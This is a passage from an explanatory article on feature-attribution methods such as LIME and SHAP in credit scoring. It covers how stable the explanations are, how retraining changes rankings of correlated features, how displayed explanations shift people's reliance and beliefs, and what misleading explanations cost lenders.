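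s-LIME suits smooth models, but many credit models are built from decision trees, whose output stays flat between thresholds. If the neighbourhood is too small to cross a threshold, s-LIME gives every feature a weight of zero, which is correct for tiny changes but useless to the applicant. The method also doesn't work for text, because a word is either present or absent. The same problem arises with whether an applicant came through a referral partner.

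### The length of the list and the number of ranges

Asking for seven features instead of six can change the rest of the list as well as add an entry, because the package uses a different selection method for lists of more than six. The feature for a referral partner that sent one applicant in 50 can be missing from a list of six and come first on a list of seven. A validator who compared the two lists might mistake the change in selection method for a change in the model.

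Changing the number of ranges can also reverse the order of two features. Suppose a model computes A + 0.4 × B, where A and B are scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the applicant has 72 on A and 95 on B. As in the income example, each feature's weight is its coefficient times the gap between its average in the applicant's range and its average in the other ranges.

| Ranges | Weight of A | Weight of B |
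|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | 16.7 | 20 |
| Deciles | 27.8 | 20 |

With quartiles, 72 falls in the range from 50 to 75, and LIME compares it with a mixture of lower and higher values that partly cancel out. With deciles, it falls in the range from 70 to 80, and the average of that range is further from the average of the other values. B's weight doesn't change, because the applicant is in the top range either way. More samples wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because each set of weights is correct for the comparison LIME makes under that setting.

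### Two indices for repeated runs

Visani and colleagues measured LIME's stability by running it several times on the same case and model. Their Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the share of listed features that two runs have in common, averaged over every pair of runs. Two lists of seven features that share five score 5/7, or 71%.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the features' weights across runs. For each feature, it puts a 95% confidence interval around the weight in every run that lists the feature, then calculates the share of pairs of intervals that overlap. The index is the average of these shares over the features.

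Visani and colleagues tested both indices on data from several Italian lenders, covering 56,311 borrowers, 3% of whom were bad payers. They trained a gradient boosting model with 20 features and ran LIME ten times on one borrower, whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer. Each explanation listed seven features.

| Kernel width | Ridge penalty | VSI | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 89.44% | 92.7% |
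| 1.3 | 0.001 | 14.17% | 57.46% |

The model and the borrower were the same in both rows, so a poor choice of settings was enough to make the explanations unstable. Both settings changed at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Under the stable settings, the most important features were the borrower's credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments, which makes financial sense. The figures come from one borrower, so they can't be used to estimate how often lenders get unstable lists.

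The VSI of 14.17% is surprisingly low, because ten lists of seven features drawn from only 20 must overlap by at least 29% on average, however LIME chooses them. Either the software split some features into several columns, or some runs gave fewer than seven features a non-zero weight, as can happen with a very narrow kernel.

A high CSI also doesn't show that the weights vary too little to matter. If the intervals correctly reflect sampling noise, about 99% of pairs will overlap whether LIME draws 100 samples or 5,000, because noisier weights get wider intervals. The example with 100 samples would therefore score about 99%, even though more than a third of its runs rank the features wrongly. A low CSI can show that the weights vary more than the interval formula predicts. Visani and colleagues also warn that consistent explanations may still describe the model's behavior poorly.

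### Different kinds of stability on German Credit

Researchers often test explanation methods on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, used it to study a different kind of stability: whether an explanation survives small errors in the applicant's data. They added random noise of about 3% to each numerical value, made 20 noisy copies of each applicant, and explained them all. Their Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) is

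$$\mathrm{CIES}(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar{D}}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_w}\right).$$

$\bar{D}$ is the average change in the attributions across the noisy copies, and $\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_w$ is the size of the original attributions. Both weight features near the top of the original list more heavily: the first counts twice as much as the second and 20 times as much as the twentieth. A score of 1 means the noise didn't change the attributions, and a score of 0 means they changed by at least their original size.

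These are the average scores for 100 applicants, with models trained on the original, unbalanced data:

| Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.791 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.654 |
| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.636 |
| CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.713 |

LIME was less stable than SHAP for every model, but this may be due more to LIME's own sampling than to the noise in the applicants' data. The version of SHAP in this test computes exact values for decision trees, so it always gives the same answer for the same input, while LIME draws new samples for each noisy copy. If the researchers used LIME's default ranges, most copies should get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, because a 3% change rarely moves a value into another range. To find out how much of the gap came from sampling, they would also have had to rerun LIME on the unaltered data.

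A different definition of stability could reverse the result. If a test changed values only within LIME's ranges and drew enough samples to eliminate the noise, LIME would score almost perfectly, because it can't detect changes within a range. SHAP would score lower whenever the model responded to those changes. LIME would be stable here because it ignores information, so a ranking of methods by stability means little unless readers know how stability was defined.

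Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, used the same dataset to study the effects of retraining a lender's model. In one test, they trained five XGBoost models and ranked the features by SHAP. Job type and telephone ownership swapped order in 40% of cases. This is compatible with the high SHAP scores in the table, because Văduva and colleagues tested changes to the applicant's data while keeping the same model. CIES also gives little weight to low-ranked features, and neither job nor telephone was in Caraker and colleagues' top four.

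### Why retraining can change a faithful ranking

Two equally accurate models can rely on different features, like the earlier pair in which one used stated income and the other used confirmed income. Correct explanations of those two models would list different features first.

Caraker and colleagues turn this into a theorem about rankings of correlated features. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is larger.
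- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it has no ties.

No ranking can have all three properties if, for every pair of features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a larger attribution and another model gives the second a larger one.

The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one of the two income fields first, say stated income. A stable ranking must then do the same for the second model. But that model uses confirmed income, so a faithful ranking must put confirmed income first. The same argument works if the ranking starts with confirmed income.

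The assumption contains most of the conflict, so how often lenders will run into it is a separate question. Caraker and colleagues argue that if two correlated features are equally useful and the training method has no built-in preference, each will come first about half the time. If one is more useful, the chance that a newly trained model reverses the usual order is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

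where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two attributions across retrained models, $\sigma$ is how much that gap varies from one model to another, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is half as large as its variation, the chance is about 31%. The wrong-order figures for LIME's samples come from the same kind of calculation, but there the variation shrinks as the number of samples grows. Here it doesn't, because more perturbed samples tell LIME more about one model and nothing about the next.

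The theorem still allows each individual model to have a faithful ranking. If the lender's model uses stated income, the validator can correctly rank it first. A change in the ranking after retraining may be a warning she needs, because the new model will behave differently from the old one if the lender stops checking that the two fields match.

### Results beyond SHAP

The proof doesn't depend on the method used to calculate the attributions, so it also covers LIME. However, Caraker and colleagues mostly used SHAP in their experiments and did not test LIME. They tested some other methods on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs, and called a pair unstable if its order changed in more than 10% of cases. By that standard, 41% of pairs were unstable with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance. The figure was 92% for an approximation of SAGE, which divides a model's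 accuracy among its features, and 94% for a method modelled on Boruta, which compares features with shuffled copies. They also found some instability in a language model's attention weights, but they treat that result as preliminary.

Retraining caused far more instability than sampling noise in an experiment by Caraker and colleagues. They explained a single neural network 20 times with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's inputs and outputs and, like LIME, relies on random samples. With the smaller sample of comparison cases, 11% of pairs were unstable. When they trained 20 networks and explained each one, 87% were. LIME's sampling noise could be larger or smaller than KernelSHAP's, so the ratio may differ for LIME.

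### Retrained credit models

Caraker and colleagues also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) and three unrelated features. They trained 25 XGBoost models and compared the reasons for denial across models for the same applicants. Of 6,602 denied applicants, 43.2% got a different top reason depending on the model, and the top two reasons changed between models for 71.8%. Salary and bonus changed places most often, for 10.8% of denied applicants.

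These figures seem to count an applicant as affected if the top reason differs in even one of the 25 models, so retraining a model once would not necessarily change the top reason for 43.2% of applicants. If the top reason is salary in 24 models and bonus in one, two models picked at random will have different top reasons only 8% of the time. The researchers also designed the five kinds of income to be correlated, which makes it more likely that one will replace another as the top reason.

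In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features, including the borrower's age and length of credit history (correlation 0.86). None of the pairs was unstable. The correlated features differed in importance, with age, for example, contributing about three times as much as length of credit history. This suggests that correlation alone doesn't cause instability. However, the test ranked features by their average importance across borrowers, so it doesn't rule out changes in the top reasons for individual borrowers.

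Attributions were less stable for data on credit card customers in Taiwan. The data include bill amounts from six consecutive months, some of which have correlations of about 0.95. The ranking of one pair of months' bills still changed 16% of the time after the researchers had averaged the attributions of 25 models.

Caraker and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging, which they call DASH. They also suggest reporting features as tied when the models don't consistently rank one higher. In the loan simulation, DASH made every denied applicant's top reason stable, though 12.3% of cases had tied income features. But averaging describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, and only one of them refused the applicant. If that model used her stated income while most of the others used her confirmed income, the averaged list would be stable but still put the wrong field first.

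## How a displayed explanation changes what people believe

Whether a wrong or unstable list does harm depends on what its readers do with it. The most obvious danger is overreliance, or following a model's advice when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting correct advice.

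### Why agreement measures neither

Some studies measure only how often people agree with the model, which does not separate the two mistakes. Suppose two loan officers each see 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| | Officer A follows | Officer B follows |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct recommendations | 78 | 60 |
| 20 wrong recommendations | 2 | 20 |

Both officers agree with the model 80 times, but A makes four mistakes while B makes 40, because B follows every wrong recommendation and rejects a quarter of the correct ones.

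*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, measured automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, by how often participants agreed with the AI. They agreed 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that was not significant. Even a large drop in agreement would not have shown whether participants were rejecting more bad advice or more good advice.

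Agreement rates are more informative when they are very high and the researchers know how much of the advice was wrong. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, with SHAP and other explanations. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the incorrect ones.

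It is better to report results for correct and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but made them no better at spotting wrong advice. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

These figures include people who would have reached the same answer without the AI's advice, so they don't show how often the advice changed someone's mind. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recorded each person's choice before showing the AI's suggestion, then counted how often people who had chosen correctly switched to a wrong suggestion. Among people with experience of AI, this happened most often with bar charts, which LIME also uses (59%). Among people without that experience, it happened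 most often with written explanations (73%).

### An investment game with LIME

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested how LIME affects decisions and beliefs. They recruited 607 laypeople online to play an investment game. In each round, participants saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and chose whether to keep 10 units of money or invest them. If they invested, they received 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. To earn the most on average, they should invest whenever they thought the chance of repayment was above 50%. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay.

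Everyone first made decisions about ten borrowers without help, then about 20 new borrowers with help from a model that was right about 69% of the time. One group saw only the model's predictions, while the other also saw LIME's coloured bars for the ten traits. Finally, everyone decided about the original ten borrowers again, without help. The researchers gave no feedback at any stage. The table shows how often participants made the choice that earned them more money.

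| Group | Before, no help | With predictions | Afterwards, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and LIME | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The group that saw LIME did worse than the other group, and worse than it had done alone. LIME reduced the weight these participants gave to the overall prediction by about 27%, so they weren't following the model too closely. They paid more attention to particular traits instead. When the model predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, they refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% in the other group. Yet the most competitive borrowers repaid about as often as everyone else (77% and 80%).

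They seem to have counted competitiveness twice. A prediction already takes into account every trait the model uses, including those that LIME lists as evidence against it. A loan officer could make the same mistake. Suppose the model puts an applicant's risk at 17%, below the lender's limit of 20%, and LIME gives the referral partner a weight of +0.06. If the officer refuses her because of the partner, he adds a penalty that the 17% already includes, relying too much on the explanation and too little on the prediction.

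The size of the loss is hard to apply to real lending. Nearly four in five borrowers repaid, so a participant who always invested would have done better than both groups and the model. The study shows that LIME worsened people's choices in this game, but it doesn't show how much LIME would cost a lender with a more useful model. It also didn't compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, so it can't show how much LIME's own errors add to the harm.

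### Changes that outlasted the explanations

Bauer and colleagues estimated from people's choices how much weight they gave to each trait. These are the changes due to LIME, beyond any effect of the predictions:

| Trait | LIME's explanations | Change while people saw them | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong evidence against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strong evidence for repayment | +95% | +59% |
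| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −45% | Not significant |

People already considered competitiveness a bad sign and patience a good one, and LIME strengthened both beliefs. They had also given agreeableness by far the most weight, which LIME contradicted. They relied on agreeableness less while they could see the explanations, then went back to relying on it as before. The group that saw only predictions had no significant lasting changes. An earlier version of the paper, *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), also found that belief changes depended on how much people trusted the model's accuracy.

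This pattern looks like confirmation bias, people's tendency to accept information more readily when it supports what they already believe. But the game measured beliefs only indirectly, and the belief about agreeableness was the only strong one that LIME clearly contradicted. So Bauer and colleagues ran a second study in which they asked people directly about their beliefs.

This time, 153 German property professionals with almost 14 years' experience on average estimated the price per square metre of real apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. One group had no help, another saw a model's predictions, and a third also saw explanations from SHAP, rather than LIME, showing how many euros each feature added to or took off the predicted price. Before and after this stage, everyone used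 sliders to say how much they thought each feature was worth.

Beliefs changed by €299 on average in the group with explanations, compared with about €165 in each of the other two groups. The next table shows how much an expert's final estimate of a feature's value rose for each extra euro that SHAP assigned to it, given the same initial estimate. An explanation counts as agreeing if it had the same sign as the expert's initial estimate.

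| Expert's initial belief | Explanation disagreed | Explanation agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | €0.30 | €0.47 |
| Low confidence | €0.34 | €0.45 |
| High confidence | €0.15 | €0.45 |

Confident and unconfident experts responded about equally to explanations that agreed with them, but confident experts gave much less weight to explanations that disagreed. For beliefs held with low confidence, the difference between the responses to agreeing and disagreeing explanations was not significant.

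Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it confirmed her belief. That is true if she knows how reliable the explanation is. If she doesn't, its conflict with a well-founded belief is evidence that it is wrong. LIME's weights often depend on its settings, so some caution about explanations that contradict her beliefs may be sensible. But that caution won't help her detect a false attribution that matches her prejudice.

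People don't always resist advice that contradicts them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people in the United States estimated the probability that someone was over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation without an explanation. Those who had been nearly certain moved further when the AI disagreed than when it agreed, partly because someone who is already 95% sure can't become much surer. The result also concerns estimates about individual cases, and an expert may accept that a particular apartment is worth less than she thought without changing her mind about what a balcony is worth.

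Explanations also affected how people priced property in a market the model was not trained on. At the end of the study, the property professionals priced an apartment without help. It was in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market.

| Group | Few Green voters in the district | Many Green voters in the district |
|---|---|---|
| No help earlier | €4,752 | €5,231 |
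| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and SHAP | €3,140 | €6,092 |

For Frankfurt and Cologne, SHAP had shown a difference of about €1,265 between districts with many and few Green voters. The experts who had seen this estimated the difference in Chemnitz at nearly €3,000. Each average comes from a few dozen people at most, and the evidence is weaker for districts with many Green voters. The study found that the experts applied what they had seen to another city, but not that this made them less accurate there, since the groups' estimates were about equally far from the actual prices.

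### Reading a weight as a cause

A correct reading of a LIME weight differs from a causal claim by only a few words. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model predicts app downloads, and "peer influence" has a positive weight for one user. This means that more peer influence raises the model's estimate of her chance of downloading the app. Without the words "the model's estimate of", the sentence becomes a claim about why people download apps.

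*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes how people can mistake a correlation for a cause when they read explanations from a tool that assesses the risk of long-term unemployment. If the explanation lists "56+" as a reason for a high score, the reader may conclude that being over 55 causes long-term unemployment. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) warn in *To explain or not to explain?* that clinicians may make the same mistake.

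Researchers also overinterpret attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several unjustified statements from published papers, including the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. With LIME's default settings for tables, this claim is usually wrong even about the surrogate model, because LIME groups values into ranges and a one-unit change often leaves a value in the same range.

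Some readers mistakenly assume that attributions are causal and make plans based on them. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how ordinary users understand explanations, some participants made this assumption. One who was considering how to improve her health said that "you could target the biggest factors."

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of overinterpretation on 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. One explanation they showed participants was a bar chart of how important each input was to a model that predicted the risk of a disease. It looked like a LIME chart but described the whole model and didn't show whether an input raised or lowered the risk. Participants judged whether statements about the chart were true, false or impossible to infer.

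For statements that people could check against the chart, 68% answered correctly. They did much worse on statements that they couldn't check, such as the claim that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. Only 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer even with the type of explanation that gave the best results, and significantly fewer did so with the bar chart. People who drew an unjustified conclusion from the chart were more confident than those who saw its limits. These explanations accurately described simple models, so the mistakes came from the readers. LIME's charts show the direction of each effect, which should prevent this error but not stop readers from drawing conclusions about the disease from the model.

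### Taking a short list as complete

Highlighting a few features can discourage people from looking at the rest of the case. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, with help from a language model and, in some groups, words highlighted by LIME. Among those who said they had used the explanations, 27% in the beer task and 32% in the book task said they used them to read faster. The researchers point out that someone who stops at a highlighted positive sentence may miss a negative ending. A loan officer could similarly read only the listed reasons and skip the rest of the file.

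Readers also guess at what an explanation leaves out. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) usually understood the ranking of features, but when they needed information that the explanation didn't contain, they made plausible assumptions. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) found something similar when it showed people the words that a model used to detect fake reviews. When a word had no obvious connection to fake reviews, participants invented reasons for it, which were often wrong. When the researchers offered explanations for the words, most participants accepted the ones that fitted their own rules of thumb.

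A loan officer who sees the referral partner on a list might likewise decide that the partner attracts desperate borrowers, and so mistake a shortcut for good judgement. These studies show that people skim and guess, but they are only indirect evidence that readers believe an unlisted feature played no part in the prediction. A missed shortcut is dangerous when readers believe this.

### Taking a plausible list as proof

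An explanation can list sensible reasons for a wrong prediction. For example, a patient can have low oxygen and a fever without having pneumonia. The reader therefore has to judge whether the reasons are sufficient as well as relevant.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* describes an experiment in which about 100 people in each group judged 50 reviews, and the model was right about 84% of them. For beer reviews, people who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw LIME's highlights were right 88% of the time. The difference was small because the highlights improved people's answers when the model was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

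Book reviews were an exception, with LIME's highlights improving accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were easy to spot, and that participants, who learned after every review whether they had been right, became more sceptical. A doctor or loan officer may have to wait months to learn whether a prediction was correct, and a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

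More recent experiments with written explanations found similar effects. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when given a neutral explanation than when given none. More persuasive wording didn't increase this further, so an explanation may not need to be forcefully worded to have an effect.

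Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. After the explanation, they were more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8%. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so their accuracy could have risen much further.

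### Seeing the advice before forming a view

A doctor who sees "pneumonia, 64%" before examining the patient may look mainly for signs of pneumonia. One remedy is to ask people for their own judgement first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the two main ways to reduce overreliance as encouraging people to consider the evidence themselves and helping them understand the system, often by giving them explanations.

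The layout of the screen may influence whether people start with the model's answer or their own. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, participants judging reviews more often described the model's answer as a starting point than as a check on their own. With law school admission test questions, where the AI's advice was in a separate part of the screen, more people used it as a check. But these questions were also harder and took longer, so the layout may not have caused the difference.

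Forming a view before seeing an explanation doesn't fully protect people either. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, bar charts and written explanations led participants to abandon correct choices. Since all participants chose before seeing the advice, the results don't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen it first.

### When an odd explanation lowers trust

Explanations don't always make people more trusting. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students reviewed 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs. The system was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% of the time for others. One group saw highlights on telling features such as ears and snouts, another saw highlights on the background or vague patches of fur, and a third saw none. The researchers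 drew the highlights by hand, so that only their meaningfulness differed.

Students who saw the meaningless highlights underestimated the system's accuracy, whether it was high or low, even though they could easily see which labels were right. Meaningful highlights did not raise estimates above those of the group without explanations. These results don't contradict the review experiment, because Nourani and colleagues asked participants to estimate the system's overall accuracy, not to decide whether to accept a particular answer that might be wrong.

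Distrusting an odd explanation protects the reader when the oddity reveals why the AI made a mistake. A doctor who sees that a hospital tag is the main reason for a diagnosis should question the diagnosis. Similarly, participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. But in the responses that *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* analysed, only 17 people described using explanations to check the AI's reasoning, so this protection may be uncommon.

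Distrust does harm when the prediction is correct but its explanation looks strange. The model may have learned a real pattern that the reader doesn't know about, or LIME may have attributed the prediction to the wrong features. Nourani and colleagues stress that an explanation can seem meaningless to people and still describe the model accurately.

An odd list of features from LIME can be a useful warning but a poor reason to reject a prediction. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, of which 840 are correct, and LIME gives odd lists for 10% of the correct predictions and 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 84 correct predictions and 64 wrong ones with odd lists, so a prediction with an odd list is still more likely to be right than wrong.

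| | Odd list | Plausible list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 84 | 756 |
| Wrong prediction | 64 | 96 |

Predictions with an odd list are wrong 43% of the time, compared with 11% for those with a plausible list. But a doctor who reversed every prediction with an odd list would correct 64 mistakes and create 84 new ones. She would do better to use the odd lists to decide which patients to examine again. Even then, she would have no warning about the other 96 wrong predictions, which have plausible lists.

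## Wrong explanations in lending and investment

A misleading explanation costs a lender money only if it changes which loans the lender makes. This can happen when a validator approves a model that relies on a shortcut, when a loan officer follows or overrules a score for a bad reason, or when the lender tells a refused applicant to fix the wrong thing. An investor can lose money more directly, by trading on a feature that carries no signal. Researchers have tested how people use explanations in loan decisions and how useful the listed reasons are to applicants, but the costs of a bad model approval or a bad trade have to be estimated from assumptions.

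### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose a lender earns £1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £6,000 on a default. If the true risk of default is $p$, the expected profit in pounds is

$$1000(1-p) - 6000p = 1000 - 7000p.$$

This is zero when $p$ is 1/7, or 14.3%, so lending pays below that risk and loses money above it. (The lender in the earlier example refused applicants above 20%, which would make sense if a default cost it only £4,000.)

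| True risk of default | Expected profit from lending | Mistake | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +£650 | Refusing | £650 |
| 10% | +£300 | Refusing | £300 |
| 25% | −£750 | Accepting | £750 |
| 40% | −£1,800 | Accepting | £1,800 |

Each percentage point between an applicant's true risk and 14.3% adds £70 to the cost of a mistake. An explanation that changes decisions only for applicants whose risk is close to 14.3% therefore does little damage, even if it changes those decisions often.

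### A validator approves a model that uses a shortcut

A shortcut affects every applicant who has the feature, so its cost grows with the number of applications. Suppose the lender gets 10,000 applications a year, 200 of them through the referral partner. These 200 applicants have a true risk of 10%, but the model adds six percentage points because of the partner, and the lender refuses them all at 16%. It forgoes 200 × £300 = £60,000 a year. The shortcut could also make the lender accept applicants it should refuse. If the partner used to send reliable borrowers and now sends people with a true risk of 25%, a model that still puts them at 12% will accept them all, and the lender will lose £150,000.

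The model causes these losses, and LIME only fails to prevent them. The validator may have read lists that omitted the partner, or she may have seen it and thought it reasonable to consider. Only the part of the loss that a better check would have prevented can be attributed to the explanation.

This kind of mistake is easy to make with some real inputs because they look sensible. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for unfair lending. A validator who saw "two years in current job" on a LIME list would probably not object.

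A feature can also matter to a decision but barely appear in the explanation. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of five models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. A previous default was one of the strongest signs of risk in a simple logistic regression, but SHAP ranked it 16th of 17 features in the combined model. They attribute the low ranking to the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects the applicant's credit history. A validator could wrongly conclude from the ranking that past defaults hardly affected the model's decisions. If the feature were a shortcut instead of a legitimate sign of risk, she could miss it in the same way.

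Models that read text have many more possible shortcuts to learn. In *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used LIME to see which words in loan officers' written assessments influenced a model's predictions. They found that a word's effect depended heavily on its context. Their data covered 2,460 small-business loans from a Chinese bank, but only 60 of the borrowers defaulted. With so few defaults, many words will look informative by chance. A word that appears in 20 assessments and has nothing to do with default has about a 1.2% chance of appearing in three or more that ended in default. Among a thousand such words, about 12 would do so, and each would appear to carry at least six times the average risk. If the model learned some of these words, LIME could correctly report their influence on its predictions, and a validator would have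 to recognise that the words had no real connection with default.

### A loan officer follows or overrules the score

If an officer refuses an applicant because of the referral partner, although the model correctly put her risk at 10%, the lender forgoes an expected £300. If he accepts an applicant because the model underestimated her 25% risk and its reasons looked sound, the lender loses an expected £750. The first mistake resembles the investment game in the previous section, in which people who saw LIME's bars made worse choices than people who saw only the predictions.

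Mistakes like these can easily cancel the benefit of a better model. At the thresholds that Pratama and Tseng chose, their combined model accepted six fewer defaulters than a random forest and refused four fewer good borrowers, out of 6,517 applicants. At a loss of £6,000 for each default and £1,000 for each good borrower refused, that is an improvement of £40,000. Officers would cancel it by wrongly refusing 133 applicants, about 2% of the total, who each had a 10% risk of default.

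Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared two kinds of explanation using data from two of their earlier experiments. Participants were recruited online, with 146 judging loans and 96 judging job candidates. None of them saw LIME explanations. One group in each experiment saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction, using SHAP for the loans. The other group saw what Cau and Spano call model-centric explanations, which were rules for the loans and summaries of the model's overall behaviour for the job candidates.

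In the loan task, each participant judged eight applications with the help of a random forest trained on a public dataset of 614 applications. The model was 83% accurate in tests, but the researchers chose the eight cases so that it was right in half of them. They also balanced the cases by whether the screen showed high or low confidence. Participants earned an extra £0.12 for each correct answer.

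When the model was right, displayed confidence mattered more than the type of explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8, and feature contributions multiplied them by about 1.5. The fitted equation implies roughly these accuracy rates:

| Model was right and showed | Rules or summaries | Feature contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 49% | 59% |
| High confidence | 73% | 81% |

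The paper puts the gain from feature contributions at about 6%, though its coefficients imply eight or nine percentage points.

Cau and Spano then looked at overreliance in 133 decisions for which the model was wrong and showed low confidence. The results depended on participants' need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Feature contributions seemed to make people with low scores less likely to copy the wrong answer and people with high scores more likely to do so. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may use the feature contributions to convince themselves that the model's answer is right.

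| Need for cognition | Rules or summaries, rate in the text | Feature contributions, rate in the text | Rules or summaries, rate implied by the equation | Feature contributions, rate implied by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 11% | 81% | 62% |
| High | 17% | 24% | 67% | 80% |

The rates in the paper's text and those implied by its published equation agree on the direction of each effect but differ greatly in size. The equation's baseline is the hiring task, so a separate adjustment for loans might explain the gap, but the published table doesn't include one. The evidence for the opposite effects is also weak (p = 0.041), and the reduction among people with a low score is not significant on its own. It would be premature for a bank to choose explanations according to its officers' personalities.

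The experiment's loan task also didn't really compare a local explanation with a summary of the whole model, because its rules were Anchors, which normally explain one prediction and others like it. The analysis left out people who saw no explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

An officer is likely to follow a prediction shown with high confidence, which helps when the model is right. But the confidence figure applies only to the prediction, not to LIME's explanation of it. A prediction can have 95% confidence even when LIME's surrogate fits the model badly, so high confidence is no reason to trust the listed features.

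### An applicant fixes the wrong thing

An applicant may spend months acting on the reasons in her refusal letter. If she uses £3,000 of savings to pay down debt and the model still refuses her, she has lost the use of that money. If her true risk was 10% all along, the lender has also forgone £300 a second time.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested how often explanations from LIME and SHAP name something that would actually help. They define a feature's responsiveness score as

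$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = \text{approve} \;\big|\; x' \in R_j(x)\big),$$

where $R_j(x)$ contains every version of the application that the person could reach by changing feature $j$. It leaves out impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and includes unavoidable side effects, such as growing older while building up a longer account history. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one. Her score for the number of loans is therefore 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so its score is 1, and age scores 0.

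The researchers trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the four features with the largest attributions for each refused person. They counted how many of these lists included at least one feature with a score above zero. The first column below shows how many refused people could have been approved by changing a single feature, which is the upper limit for any set of lists.

| Dataset and model | One change would be enough | LIME lists such a feature | SHAP lists such a feature | LIME without unchangeable features |
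|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans, logistic regression | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 23.2% |
| Home equity loans, XGBoost | 25.3% | 6.8% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 29.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 68.4% |

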